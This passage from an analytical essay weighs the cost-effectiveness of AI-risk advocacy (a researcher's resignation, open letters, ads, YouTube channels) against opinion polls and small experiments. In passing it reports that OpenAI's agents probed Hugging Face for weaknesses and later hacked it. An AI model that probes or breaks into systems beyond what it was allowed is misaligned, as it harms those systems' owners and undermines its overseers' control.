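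Jacob Coxon himself bore most of the costs of his resignation, including the Anthropic shares he gave up by leaving early. Axios didn't report what the shares were worth. Whether to count them depends on whose costs are at issue. No donor paid for them, and they weren't used up as an editor's working day is, since Anthropic's other shareholders now own slightly more of the company. But Coxon still lost them, and the prospect of a similar loss will matter to the next employee who considers resigning, so it affects how many such resignations campaigners can expect.

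Legal risk is even harder to price. Getting coverage has led to arrests and trials for Stop AI's members, and someone who accuses a former employer may need a lawyer before saying anything. Revealing nothing confidential is the easiest way to limit the risk, but it weakens the story. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, complained that Coxon had offered no emails, screenshots or specific incidents. Publishing internal emails could have made Coxon's case more convincing, but it could also have led to legal action against him.

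Failed letters are probably the largest cost that people leave out, whereas an advertiser's accounts already include the ads that nobody remembered. If each letter costs $75,000 and one in five gets national coverage, the cost per successful letter is $375,000.

### Advertising value equivalence

Public relations firms have long justified their fees with advertising value equivalence (AVE), which values a story at the price of an ad that would fill the same space or airtime. If a newspaper sells half a page for $50,000, a half-page article about an open letter is valued at $50,000. Some firms then multiplied that figure by three or more, on the theory that readers trust articles more than ads.

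In 2010, practitioners from 33 countries met in Barcelona and agreed on seven principles for measuring public relations. One of these Barcelona Principles, kept in the 2015 and 2020 revisions, is that advertising value equivalency (AVE) does not measure the value of public relations. The basic objection is that AVE measures what a newspaper charges for space, not whether anybody read the article, understood it or changed their mind. A hostile article also counts as much as a friendly one, so a column that calls Coxon's prediction preposterous would add to the total, and a longer column would add more.

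The figure also does not represent money saved, because an organisation that gets half a page of coverage would rarely have bought half a page of advertising.

Ad prices also vary for reasons unrelated to the coverage, so the estimated value of coverage depends on which price the analyst uses. Coxon's thread had 150 million views by 10 September 2026. Those views would be worth $450,000 at Miotti and colleagues' lowest YouTube price of $3 per thousand, $1.35 million at the $9 average, and $9.75 million at the $65 that Compete Everywhere paid in its most expensive campaign, during a closely fought election.

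Advertising value equivalency (AVE) estimates fairly well how much a campaigner would have spent to buy the same amount of space. That number is of some use to a donor choosing between ads and a press officer, but it doesn't measure the effect on readers.

### Viewer-minutes per dollar

Abramovitch and Chen, whose forum post rates AI safety videos by minutes watched per dollar, also estimated that figure for advertising. Promoting an existing YouTube video costs about three cents for a view of about 15 seconds, or roughly 8 minutes per dollar. A 30-second spot during the 2025 Super Bowl cost $8 million and reached 120 million Americans, or 7.5 minutes per dollar. Neither figure includes the cost of making the ad. They calculate that paying strangers the world's average income, about $6 an hour, to watch videos would get 10 minutes per dollar, slightly more than either kind of advertising.

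Other ad prices are easy to convert to the same unit:

$$\text{minutes per dollar} = \frac{1000}{\text{CPM}} \times \frac{\text{seconds watched per impression}}{60}$$

This also gives the number of seconds an average impression from each kind of advertising would have to last to deliver 8 minutes per dollar.

| Advertising | CPM | Seconds needed for 8 minutes per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| Colorado wildlife campaign (R&R Partners) | $8.67 | 4.2 |
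| YouTube average (Miotti and colleagues) | $9 | 4.3 |
| Facebook and Instagram video (Compete Everywhere) | $16 | 7.7 |
| Promoted YouTube video (Abramovitch and Chen) | $30 | 14.4 |
| Super Bowl spot (Abramovitch and Chen) | $67 | 32 |

Four to eight seconds seems about right for an online ad that many people skip or scroll past, so 8 minutes per dollar is a reasonable round number. It may be too low for FLI's television ads. If viewers watched the full minute, FLI would have got more than 8 minutes per dollar at any CPM below $125. But a television ad that plays to an empty room can still count as an impression.

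Good AI safety channels on YouTube, by contrast, deliver 150 to 300 *quality-adjusted* minutes per dollar, according to Abramovitch and Chen. It is tempting to divide 150 by 8 and conclude that the channels are at least 19 times better than ads, but the two figures are in different units. To get the adjusted figure, they multiply the minutes watched by three weights:

$$\text{adjusted minutes} = \text{minutes watched} \times Q_a \times Q_f \times Q_m$$

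$Q_a$ is the importance of the audience, where a randomly chosen human counts as 1. Every channel got at least 2, and Robert Miles, the YouTuber whom AI safety researchers most often name as an influence, got 12. $Q_f$ is how well the video gets its message across compared with an average Miles video, and everyone else got 0.5 or less. $Q_m$ runs from −1 to 1 and depends on how far the funder agrees with the message. A channel that delivers 50 raw minutes per dollar, with $Q_a = 8$, $Q_f = 0.5$ and $Q_m = 1$, scores 200.

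A fair comparison needs the same weights on both sides. Abramovitch and Chen give the Super Bowl spot a weight of 3 for its mostly American audience, which brings it to 24 minutes per dollar. But they don't adjust it for how well it gets the message across, which implicitly treats a 30-second commercial as equal to a Miles video. If the spot deserved the 0.1 they gave a set of TikTok clips, it would come to 2.4 minutes per dollar. The good channels are 6 to 12 times better than the spot if it yields 24 minutes per dollar, and 60 to 125 times better if it yields 2.4.

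Those TikTok clips belong to Michaël Trazzi, the podcaster who disputed his own estimate and joined the hunger strike outside Google DeepMind. He counted 4.15 million minutes of viewing between mid-June and early September 2025. At the $26,000 that Abramovitch insisted was the true cost, that is 160 raw minutes per dollar, 20 times the figure for ads. Abramovitch and Chen gave the clips a combined weight of about 0.1, which reduces this to 16 adjusted minutes, fewer than the Super Bowl's 24. Trazzi's combined weight of 1 keeps it at 160. Whether the clips beat a Super Bowl ad therefore depends on the weight, and well-informed people disagree about it by a factor of ten. A reader of *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, the newsletter version of the post, suggested using Anthropic's videos as the reference instead of Miles's, which would change every channel's score even if viewing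 time stayed the same.

### Corrections from the critics

The raw minutes are disputed too. Miles objected that Abramovitch and Chen had overstated his funding and left out his videos for Computerphile, a popular computing channel. He calculated that they had underestimated his cost-effectiveness by a factor of 12.5 to 14.8. They first estimated 31.6 million minutes for $1 million, or 32 raw minutes per dollar. Including the Computerphile videos raises the total to 143.7 million minutes. That is 144 minutes per dollar if the cost stays at $1 million, which was meant to include the value of his unpaid work, and almost 480 if the cost is only the roughly $300,000 he received in grants. None of these figures includes what Computerphile itself spent.

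Some channels also earn money, and Abramovitch and Chen subtract this revenue from the channels' costs. They put the podcast Cognitive Revolution at $750,000 in costs and $500,000 in revenue over two years, so they divide its minutes by $250,000. This is defensible because a donor only has to cover the gap, but it makes minutes per dollar very sensitive to small changes in revenue or costs when the two are close. If the podcast earned another $200,000, its minutes per dollar would rise fivefold with the same audience. Two of the channels that earn money ranked near the top, as one would expect from this method.

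Trazzi pointed out that some podcasts buy part of their audience through ads. When a channel buys nearly all its views, its minutes-per-dollar figure mostly reflects the price of YouTube advertising, so the channel isn't evidence that unpaid attention is cheaper.

The ranking also depends on counting minutes watched rather than views. Michael Dickens, who doubts that later minutes matter as much as early ones, recalculated it using views and found 217 views per dollar for Trazzi's TikTok clips, 36 for the channel AI in Context and 5 for Rational Animations. A promoted YouTube video that costs three cents a view gets 33 views per dollar. By this measure, ads do about as well as AI in Context, one of the most successful channels on the list, and several times better than Rational Animations. Apart from the TikTok clips, the case for funding these channels instead of ads depends almost entirely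 on how long people watch.

How much that matters depends on the value of a long viewing. One commenter would rather have 100 million people watch a two-minute introduction than four million watch for an hour. Abramovitch replied that he would take five or six million hour-long viewings over the 100 million short ones. If the value of one person's viewing grows with its length $t$ as $t^a$, his answer implies

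$$5.5 \times 60^a = 100 \times 2^a \quad\Rightarrow\quad a = \frac{\ln(100/5.5)}{\ln 30} \approx 0.85$$

With $a = 0.85$, a minute of 15-second ads is worth about 1.7 times as much as a minute of a ten-minute video. A video channel that delivers 20 times as many minutes per dollar as the ads would therefore still provide about 12 times as much value per dollar. The ads would match it only if $a$ were about 0.2, which would make ten minutes of watching worth only about 1.6 times as much as one. However, Abramovitch was comparing two minutes with an hour, and may not have meant his answer to apply to ads of a few seconds.

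For newspapers, the most direct estimate comes from the founder of the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch nonprofit that places articles about AI risk in the press. Commenting on *Early work on "GiveWell for AI Safety"*, the founder put its results at 254 raw minutes per dollar, assuming that people spend 57 seconds reading a short article and 123 reading a long one. That is about 32 times the figure for ads. But the readership numbers come mostly from circulation, and the founder admits that they may be too high. Most people who get a newspaper don't read any given article in it. If the estimate counts every copy as a reading, but only one buyer in ten read the article, the result falls to 25 minutes per dollar, which is still about three times the figure for ads, and if only one in 32 read it, newspapers do no better than ads.

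Another commenter noted that judging videos in general, rather than today's established channels, requires including the projects that collapsed or never found an audience. Results from a successful video can also mislead. AI in Context spent about $126,000, including staff time, on its first big video. A member of the team said they expected "a lot of regression to the mean", meaning the next video would do worse.

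Paid media can deliver far more than 8 minutes per dollar if the advertiser buys something people want to watch. The Brennan Center, an American law and policy institute, reports that political influencers charge from a few thousand dollars to $100,000 a post. Drew Spartz, who runs the channel AI Species, told Abramovitch and Chen's readers that a video with a million views can earn $30,000 to $70,000 from a sponsor. ControlAI hasn't published what it paid to sponsor a SciShow episode, but at that rate the episode's 1.8 million views would have cost between $54,000 and $126,000. If people watched for four minutes on average, the episode delivered 57 to 133 raw minutes per dollar. That would put a sponsored video closer to the good channels than to a Super Bowl spot.

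### Coxon's thread at advertising prices

X doesn't publish how long people look at a post. Suppose that each of the 150 million views of Coxon's thread lasted between 2 seconds, a glance while scrolling, and 15 seconds, enough to read the opening post. Then the total is between

$$150 \text{ million} \times \frac{2}{60} = 5 \text{ million minutes} \quad\text{and}\quad 150 \text{ million} \times \frac{15}{60} = 37.5 \text{ million minutes}$$

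At 8 minutes per dollar, an advertiser would have paid $0.6 million to $4.7 million for that much viewing. FLI's $8 million campaign budget would buy 64 million minutes, or 1.7 to 13 times as much as the thread produced. To match that, the thread's average view would have had to last nearly 26 seconds. So the most viewed resignation in the history of AI, despite its 150 million views, may have produced less viewing time than a mid-sized advertising budget can buy.

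This calculation works like AVE but uses minutes instead of column inches, so it has the same faults. It gives the cost of replacing the attention, not the attention's value.

Assuming Coxon gave up $200,000 in pay and working time, not counting his shares, the thread still delivered 25 to 190 minutes per dollar, or 3 to 23 times as many as ads. If his shares are included, he could have lost enough to eliminate that advantage. The thread would break even with ads at the same total loss of $0.6 million to $4.7 million.

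**Press coverage.** Counting only the thread understates what Coxon achieved. Evan Hubinger's reply had 41 million views, which adds about a quarter to the thread's total. Forlini writes that Coxon began a media tour on the day he posted, and that the singer Sheryl Crow urged her Instagram followers to take him seriously. If people spend 57 seconds on an article, every ten million readings add 9.5 million minutes, nearly twice the low estimate for the thread. There is no count of those readings, but the coverage lasted for weeks and included national television, so it could easily have produced more minutes than X did. Some of it replaced other stories about AI, so only the rest counts as a gain.

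If people believe news stories more readily than ads, a minute of news is worth more than a minute of advertising. If it is worth twice as much, the value of the thread doubles to between $1.25 million and $9.4 million. Finding the right multiplier would take experiments, and the public relations firms that assumed a multiplier of three or more had no good evidence for it.

Coxon said outright that AI could kill everyone, while FLI's ads apparently don't, so a minute spent reading his thread probably spreads much more concern about AI risk than a minute spent watching "Hands". But he was less useful to readers who wanted to act. Forlini notes that his main appeal was to other AI researchers, and she had no answer when a friend who covers the arts asked her what to do about the coming apocalypse. FLI's ads, by contrast, end with a demand that anyone can pass on to a politician.

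Advertising is better at **reaching the same people repeatedly**. Coxon's thread got most of its views on X within two days, from people all over the world, and many of them probably saw it only once or twice. FLI could spread its money over several months and target five states, whereas nobody can target a viral thread at a particular state. At average online prices, each resident would see FLI's ads 17 to 30 times. Miotti and colleagues similarly say that open letters cause a temporary spike in coverage but don't hold attention unless a sustained campaign follows. They have an interest in saying this because they are asking donors to pay for such a campaign, but the quick fall in views of Coxon's thread fits their account.

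Counting failed attempts changes the result most. If one of ten resignations gets 150 million views and the other nine average 3 million, the overall average is 17.7 million. The 3 million is roughly in line with Lichtenberg's figures of about 1 million for Mrinank Sharma and 6.1 million for Jan Leike. If each person gives up $200,000, the ten resignations deliver 3 to 22 minutes per dollar, so they could be worse than advertising or nearly three times better. Without the one big success, they deliver 0.5 to 4 minutes per dollar and do worse than advertising even on the most generous assumption. Including press coverage would improve both results, though Lichtenberg's account of the earlier departures suggests that most of it went to the one big success.

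Open letters look safer because they cost less and don't require anyone to leave a job. Including the four failures, a successful letter costs $375,000. To match what the same money would buy in ads, it has to produce 3 million minutes of reading, or about 3.2 million readings of a short article. The pause letter and the May 2023 statement very probably passed that mark, since newspapers and broadcasters in many countries reported them, but a letter that gets into only two trade newsletters and a local paper would not.

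## Opinion polls before and after bursts of coverage

Opinion polls are the main evidence on whether press coverage raised concern about AI risk. The most useful polls repeat the same question before and after an event, but there are few of them. Our World in Data notes that most surveys of American opinion on AI cover a single point in time.

### The spring and autumn of 2023

The best of the repeated poll questions about extinction first appeared in YouGov's *How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI* (2023). On 3 April, days after newspapers reported the pause letter, YouGov asked 20,810 American adults how concerned they were that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth". Nineteen percent were very concerned and 27% somewhat concerned, a total of 46%. When YouGov asked 1,989 adults the same question on 20 November, the total was 43%.

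Hinton's departure from Google, the Senate hearing, the Center for AI Safety's statement and the Bletchley Park summit all took place between those two dates. The three-point fall may be little more than sampling error, but there was clearly no lasting rise. The share who were not at all concerned grew from 17% to 23%, which is too large a change to be due to chance. Neither poll predates the pause letter, though, so these figures would not show any rise in concern it may have caused in the last days of March.

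In Britain the trend looked quite different. In 2016, YouGov began asking people there to pick up to three likely causes of human extinction, and only 5% picked robots or AI that year. According to YouGov's *There has been a 10pt increase in the number who see artificial* (2023), the share was ten points higher in 2023, after the Center for AI Safety's statement, than in February 2022, nine months before the launch of ChatGPT. Most of the increase could have come before any of the letters, in which case the American series started too late to record it. People could also choose only three causes, so AI may have gained partly because another threat, such as a pandemic, seemed less pressing than it had in early 2022.

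Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, polled 2,444 American adults in April 2023 because it doubted that "concerned" had a clear meaning. People who say they are concerned about extinction may mean that it is likely, that it would be terrible, or that they often worry about it, so Rethink Priorities asked about likelihood and everyday worry separately. Nine percent thought it at least moderately likely that AI would cause human extinction within ten years, and 22% within fifty. When asked how much they worried in daily life about AI's negative effects of any kind, 72% answered a little or not at all. Only 4% picked AI as the most likely cause of extinction, compared with 42% for nuclear war.

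These results make it unlikely that nearly half the public was alarmed about the end of the human race. Many of YouGov's respondents probably had rarely thought about the subject and gave a reasonable answer to an alarming question.

Pollsters that spring focused more on whether people agreed with the pause letter than on whether they had heard of it. YouGov found 58% to 61% in favour of a pause, depending on the wording of the question. One version mentioned that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed. Rethink Priorities told respondents only that "some" leaders had signed and that others disagreed, and found 51% in favour. Because both pollsters described the proposal to respondents, their results can't show how far the news had spread or whether people who had read it were more worried than people who hadn't.

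### From late 2024 to the summer of 2026

Concern about extinction may have been lower at the end of 2024 than in 2023. MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* reports a survey of 1,110 adults, conducted from 27 November to 3 December 2024, in which 36% were very or somewhat concerned about AI ending the human race. A year earlier, 43% had been concerned when YouGov asked a very similar question. Newspaper coverage of AI and its risks kept growing during that year, so more coverage evidently doesn't guarantee more concern about extinction.

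Other worries then grew quickly. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 55% of Americans in March 2026 expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, up from 44% in April 2025. Gallup's annual survey (2026) found that 79% expected AI to reduce the number of American jobs over the next ten years, up from 73% in 2025. Among adults under 30, that share rose from 62% to 75%. In a YouGov (2026) survey of 1,099 adult citizens around 1 April, 46% expected AI to affect society negatively and 31% positively.

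*Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center, is the poll with the best design for measuring change. Its researchers surveyed 1,330 adults between 17 February and 20 March 2026 and 1,320 between 16 June and 19 July, and 1,241 people took part both times. Opposition to new data centres "in your area" rose from 48.9% to 60.6%. The share who expected AI to have a negative impact on the United States over ten years went from 41.9% to 39.5%, which is no real change.

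So people turned sharply against data centres within four months without becoming any gloomier about AI. Commentators who treat the data-centre backlash as a sign of growing fear of AI are probably conflating two separate opinions. The second round of interviews ended before OpenAI disclosed its agents' break-ins at the end of July, so that news can't have caused the increase.

Annenberg did not ask about extinction, but YouGov did. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* compares September 2026 with 2023. Concern rose from 42% to 61% among liberals and barely changed among conservatives (45% to 44%). Liberals made up about 27% of the adults in a national CBS News poll in May 2026, so a 19-point rise among them would add about five points to the national figure over three years if moderates' concern did not change.

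If people had simply read the warnings and found them convincing, conservatives should have become at least a little more concerned. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) found a similar partisan split in confidence that AI will act in the public interest. Between late 2024 and August 2026, that confidence fell from 56% to 44% among Democrats and rose from 45% to 56% among Republicans, while the overall figure stayed at 46%. President Trump has championed AI and dismissed warnings about extinction, and many people take their views on unfamiliar subjects from politicians they trust. Some of the growth in concern among liberals may therefore be a reaction to Trump.

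### Concern without salience

From 29 May to 3 June 2026, the online magazine The Argument asked 3,008 registered voters about human extinction and their political priorities. Jain (2026) reports in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* that 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their two top issues. A quarter of voters thought extinction from AI was likely but did not name AI as a top issue.

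These three numbers also show how loosely the two opinions are connected. If 27% think extinction is likely and 25% think so without prioritising AI, only about 2% do both. The other 4% who put AI in their top two don't think extinction is likely. The chance that a voter ranks AI among the top two issues is then

$$\frac{2}{27} \approx 7\% \text{ for those who think extinction likely,} \qquad \frac{4}{73} \approx 5\% \text{ for everyone else}$$

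Voters who believe that AI will probably kill everyone seem hardly any more likely than other voters to treat it as a leading political issue. The published figures are rounded, so there may be no difference between the two groups. About two thirds of the voters who treat AI as a leading issue must do so for reasons other than extinction, perhaps concern about jobs or children.

Rethink Priorities had found something similar in 2023. People who expected AI to do more harm than good worried about it more in daily life, and this link was stronger than the one between worry and expecting extinction. One explanation it offers is that people can picture losing a job much more easily than the end of humanity. Jain thinks the danger will stay theoretical for voters until they see effects in their own lives. He compares it to abortion, where polls understated how badly the end of Roe v. Wade would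 hurt Republicans until it happened. His colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs worries that only a crisis would make AI a leading issue.

If they're right, a campaign could persuade millions of people that extinction is likely and still create almost no political pressure. Repeating The Argument's two poll questions after September 2026 would be a good test, because a former insider's warning and a series of hacks were about as close to a crisis as AI had come. No such poll seems to have been published.

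### After Coxon's resignation

Public First, a London polling company, conducted the first major poll after Jacob Coxon's posts of 8 September. It questioned 2,064 American adults online for Politico between 13 and 15 September. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 17% said it was "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. These add up to 63%, which news reports rounded to two thirds. Forty-eight percent wanted development paused because AI was already good enough, while 31% wanted it to continue.

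Public First also asked whether AI leaders who say the technology could kill humanity really believe it. About half of respondents thought they do, and 26% thought they say it to make their products look powerful. Many critics of the May 2023 statement suspected a marketing trick, a view that only a minority of respondents shared even after a week of such warnings.

CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), published on 18 September, found that most Americans worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people. They wanted to slow development but not stop it. There is no earlier figure for comparison, because the AI questions CBS News (2026) released from its May poll of 2,064 adults were about jobs, government policy and companies' motives.

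On 30 September Quinnipiac University published a second poll under the same title as its March one. In it, 73% of adults were very concerned (38%) or somewhat concerned (35%) that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Ninety-one percent thought it important for the country to set up guardrails for AI, and 86% wanted companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed them down. International Business Times' *Almost Three In Four of Americans Fear AI Could Threaten Human Survival* (2026) reports that 81% of those polled put safety ahead of staying at the forefront of AI, while 14% chose the reverse.

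Quinnipiac had also asked one of its questions in March, before the summer's hacks and Coxon's resignation:

| Day-to-day effect of AI | April 2025 | March 2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| More harm than good | 44% | 55% | 53% |

This is the clearest comparison across September 2026, and it shows no rise in pessimism. Nearly all the growth came in the year before, when no single warning reached an audience close to the size of Coxon's. But the poll question is about people's own daily lives, and Coxon warned about extinction. A reader could be fully persuaded by him and still expect AI to be useful at work in the meantime. The flat result therefore rules out a general rise in pessimism about AI in those weeks, but fear of extinction could still have jumped.

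The evidence for such a jump is thin. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) describes a poll for The Economist on 18–21 September, in which 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. The headline suggests growing concern, but unless the rise is measured from a poll taken shortly before 8 September, it could include changes from months earlier. YouGov is better placed than any other company to make that comparison because it also polled for The Economist on 28–31 August. In Britain, YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* also appeared in the week of the warnings.

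### How wording can create a rise

The 2026 poll results on extinction were 27% in June, 63% in mid-September and 73% at the end of September. These figures are not evidence that Coxon transformed public opinion, because the polls asked different questions.

| Poll | Date | What the figure counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov | April 2023 | Very or somewhat concerned that AI will end the human race | 46% |
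| YouGov | April 2023 | AI at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, no time limit | 44% |
| Rethink Priorities | April 2023 | Extinction from AI at least moderately likely within 50 years | 22% |
| Rethink Priorities | April 2023 | The same within 10 years | 9% |
| Jain | May–June 2026 | Extinction because of AI likely | 27% |
| The Express Tribune | September 2026 | At least a moderate risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity | 63% |
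| Quinnipiac University | September 2026 | Very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten survival | 73% |

The Argument counted voters who thought extinction was *likely*. Public First counted anyone who saw at least a *moderate risk*, so a person who puts the chance at 10% could be counted in the second poll but not the first. Quinnipiac's question was even easier to agree with, because it asked about concern that AI could potentially threaten survival, and such a threat may not end in extinction. The apparent trend between The Argument's poll and the Politico poll also depends on which Politico answers are counted. The Politico total of 63% is 36 points above The Argument's 27%. Counting only "almost certain" and "significant" gives 37%, a rise of ten points, and counting only "almost certain" gives 17%, a fall of ten.

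The April 2023 rows show how much wording can affect poll results even when opinion has no time to change. YouGov got 44% and Rethink Priorities 22% in the same month. Rethink Priorities set a time limit and offered different answers, but it also recruited respondents differently, so wording doesn't explain the whole gap. If the Rethink Priorities poll had come out a year before YouGov's, fear of extinction would have appeared to double.

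Two questions about jobs provide a cleaner test, because YouGov did the interviewing for both. Around 1 April 2026 it asked whether advances in AI would increase or decrease the number of jobs in the United States. It asked nearly the same thing for CBS News between 13 and 15 May, but without a "not sure" option:

| Effect on the number of American jobs | YouGov, April | CBS News, May |
|---|---|---|
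| Increase | 7% | 18% |
| Decrease | 64% | 65% |
| No effect | 11% | 17% |
| Not sure | 18% | Not offered |

The share expecting AI to create jobs went up two and a half times in six weeks. It is very unlikely that 11% of Americans became optimists that spring, when other polls showed growing fear about jobs. The simplest explanation is that people who would have said "not sure" had to choose another answer, and most of them chose one of the two milder ones. A campaigner who wanted to show that an event had increased concern could produce a similar rise by dropping "not sure" from the second poll, without changing the wording of the question.

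Poll results also depend on how many answers people may give. When Rethink Priorities asked for the single most likely cause of human extinction, 8% chose a pandemic, compared with 26% when YouGov (2025) let 1,128 adult citizens choose up to three causes in August 2025. Adding a condition to a question can also raise the figure. *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), which FLI commissioned from Bryson Gillette, surveyed 2,000 adults in the weeks before FLI's superintelligence statement. About half thought significant harm to humanity was very likely "without proper safeguards", but someone who expects good safeguards can agree with that without being worried.

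Two polls found similar levels of concern about AI and about technology in general. In February 2026 YouGov asked 2,177 adult citizens how concerned they were that "a technology" would end the human race, and 41% were very or somewhat concerned, close to the 43% who said so about AI in November 2023. Many people may have a general unease about technology that pollsters record as concern about AI when they ask about AI.

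Journalists then reword the results again. The International Business Times changed Quinnipiac's "concerned" to "fear" in its headline. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) describes the Politico poll, in which the largest group among the 63% saw only a moderate risk.

### What a before-and-after poll can't separate

Even asking an identical question on 7 and 15 September would not have isolated the effect of the resignation. Within days of Coxon's posts, Landymore recounts, Dario Amodei published his essay calling for a slowdown, and Elon Musk and Sam Altman endorsed it. Public First started interviewing the day after the essay appeared. A respondent newly worried that week might have been reacting to Coxon, to the heads of three AI companies, or to the news about rogue agents. On the day Politico published its poll, The Express Tribune reported that OpenAI's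 agents had probed Hugging Face for weaknesses two months before they hacked it.

Fear for jobs had been rising for at least a year, so it can explain a high level of concern in September but not a sudden jump. Annenberg's figures make data centres an unlikely cause of the jump too, since opposition to them grew by almost 12 points without making people more negative about AI in general. The hacks are much harder to rule out, because part of the response to Coxon probably depended on them.

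People can also mean different things by a threat to humanity. Quinnipiac asked respondents which worried them more, and 52% said humans using AI to harm humanity, while 33% said autonomous AI agents. The 73% concerned about survival must therefore include many people thinking of terrorists or governments. A newspaper story about a criminal using a chatbot could raise the 73% figure even if nobody had heard of Coxon.

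The timing of polls adds another bias. Pollsters tend to ask about extinction when it is in the news, as YouGov did just after the pause letter and Public First did just after the resignation. The existing results therefore come disproportionately from times when concern was likely to be highest, and there are too few polls from ordinary weeks to compare them with.

A poll that happened to be in the field from, say, 1 to 15 September would get around some of this, because its early respondents could be compared with its later ones on the same questions. Going back to the same people would help more. When a pollster interviews the same respondents twice, much of the random variation between samples cancels out. If $r$ is the correlation between a person's first and second answers, then roughly

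$$\text{error}_{\text{same people}} = \text{error}_{\text{new sample}} \times \sqrt{1 - r}$$

For Annenberg's data-centre question, $r$ was 0.55, so the formula predicts an error about a third smaller. The actual margin of error on the change fell from about 4.9 points to 3.6. Annenberg could interview its panel again to find out whose opinions had changed since July, but it would have no earlier answers about extinction and would still have to ask people which of September's events they had noticed.

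### States with and without FLI's ads

Advertising is easier to study in this way, because FLI launched its campaign in five states on a known date. A poll taken before and after in those states, and in similar states without the ads, would allow a comparison called difference-in-differences:

$$\text{effect of the ads} = (\text{after} - \text{before})_{\text{states with ads}} - (\text{after} - \text{before})_{\text{states without ads}}$$

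Suppose ads ran in North Carolina but not in Georgia, and support for regulating AI rose by eight points in North Carolina and five in Georgia. National news reached both states, so it probably accounts for five points of the rise in each, and the ads account for about three in North Carolina.

The "before" poll for this study already exists, apparently by accident. The AI Policy Institute's *Battleground Voters Want AI Guardrails* (2026) reports a poll of 3,969 likely voters in eight states from 2 to 8 February 2026, and FLI's campaign began on 9 February. The poll covered four of the five states on FLI's list (Iowa, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina, but not Kentucky) and four that were not on it (Alaska, Georgia, Minnesota and Ohio). All eight polled states had Senate elections that year, so they are fairly similar politically.

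Nobody appears to have published a second round. If the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for AI regulation, repeated the poll at the same size, the result would be imprecise. Its margin of error for all eight states together is 2.1 points. Splitting the sample into two equal groups raises the margin to about 3.0 for each group, and a difference-in-differences combines four such figures, which doubles it:

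$$2.1 \times \sqrt{2} \times 2 \approx 5.9 \text{ points}$$

FLI's ads would have had to shift opinion by about six points for the effect to be distinguishable from chance, which is a large shift for a single campaign. A smaller effect could still be worth the money, but to detect a three-point shift, for example, the institute would need about four times as many respondents in both rounds, and it can't add people to the first. It would also need to know where FLI spent money later in the year, because any ads in Georgia or Ohio would shrink the difference between the two groups.

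## Experiments on news stories and advertisements

Experiments can separate the effect of one warning from everything else in the news that week, which polls can't do. The researcher decides at random who sees the message, so the groups should be alike on average in every other way, and a later difference between them comes from the message or from chance. Few studies of AI risk messages use random assignment, and nobody appears to have published a randomised test of an AI risk advertisement or video. The best field experiments on news and on advertising concern other subjects, such as immigration and the re-election of a governor.

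### Before and after an article

In April 2023 the Dutch nonprofit Existential Risk Observatory tested seven recent news items. It recruited 350 Americans through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and showed each item to 50 of them. Before and after seeing their item, participants named three events that could cause human extinction within a century, estimated how likely AI was to do so, and rated their concern from 0 to 10.

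| Item | Share who gave AI more prominence as a cause of extinction | Rise in mean estimated probability | Rise in mean concern (0–10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Economist | 52% | about 8 points | 1.5 |
| CNN, interview with Stuart Russell | 48% | 9 points | 1.5 |
| CNBC, interview with Gary Marcus | 48% | 9 points | 1.3 |
| TIME, Eliezer Yudkowsky | 48% | 11 points | 1.3 |
| TIME, Otto Barten and Roman Yampolskiy | No figure | about 4 points | 1.3 |
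| Fox News article | about 30% | about 4 points | 0.9 |
| Fox News video | about 30% | about 8 points | 0.7 |

All seven items raised concern. The article by Barten, who founded the Observatory, did no better than average, which is some reassurance that the results weren't biased in favor of the people who collected them.

The Existential Risk Observatory suggests that trusted outlets persuade better. More than 80% of participants had some trust in The Economist, CNBC, CNN and TIME, compared with 55% and 62% for the two Fox News items. But the items also differ in content. The Fox video is about the White House's response to worries about AI, while Yudkowsky argues at length that everyone will die. To isolate the effect of trust, a researcher would have to show the same article under two different logos. The groups are also small. With 50 people in a group, the margin of error on a share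 near half is about 14 points, and The Economist and CNN differ by only two people in the first column. Only the gap between Fox News and the rest is clearly too large to be due to chance.

The lack of a control group is a bigger problem. Nobody read an article about gardening and then answered the same questions. A participant who has just been paid to read about AI ending humanity will naturally put AI on her second list of causes, whether or not she believes it, so the first column is partly a memory test. Everyone also had to read or watch the item. In ordinary life most people skip it, and the average effect on everyone who comes across a story is

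$$\text{average effect} = \text{share who read it} \times \text{effect on readers}$$

If one person in ten reads an article that raises readers' concern by 1.3 points, the average across everyone rises by 0.13 points. Those readers may also have been worried already. Because participants answered right after reading, the surveys can't show whether the concern lasted even a few days.

The answers people gave before reading don't have most of these faults. In an earlier round of surveys in December 2022, 6.9% of participants named AI as a possible cause of extinction without prompting. By April 2023 the share was 12.3%, a rise of 78% (the published summary mistakenly says 178%). The Existential Risk Observatory attributes the rise to the coverage that followed ChatGPT, and at least 80% of the April participants had heard of the chatbot. Across both rounds, longer articles tended to raise awareness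 in more people. This gives a little support to the view that a reader's later minutes of attention are worth paying for, though there were exceptions, and long articles differ from short ones in ways other than length.

A forum post by Noah Wilson reports a pilot study in which 52% of readers became moderately or much more concerned about catastrophic risks after a three-minute explainer on superintelligence. The study has the same problems as the Observatory's surveys, and the share of readers who became more concerned doesn't measure the size of the effect.

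### An evening at Harvard

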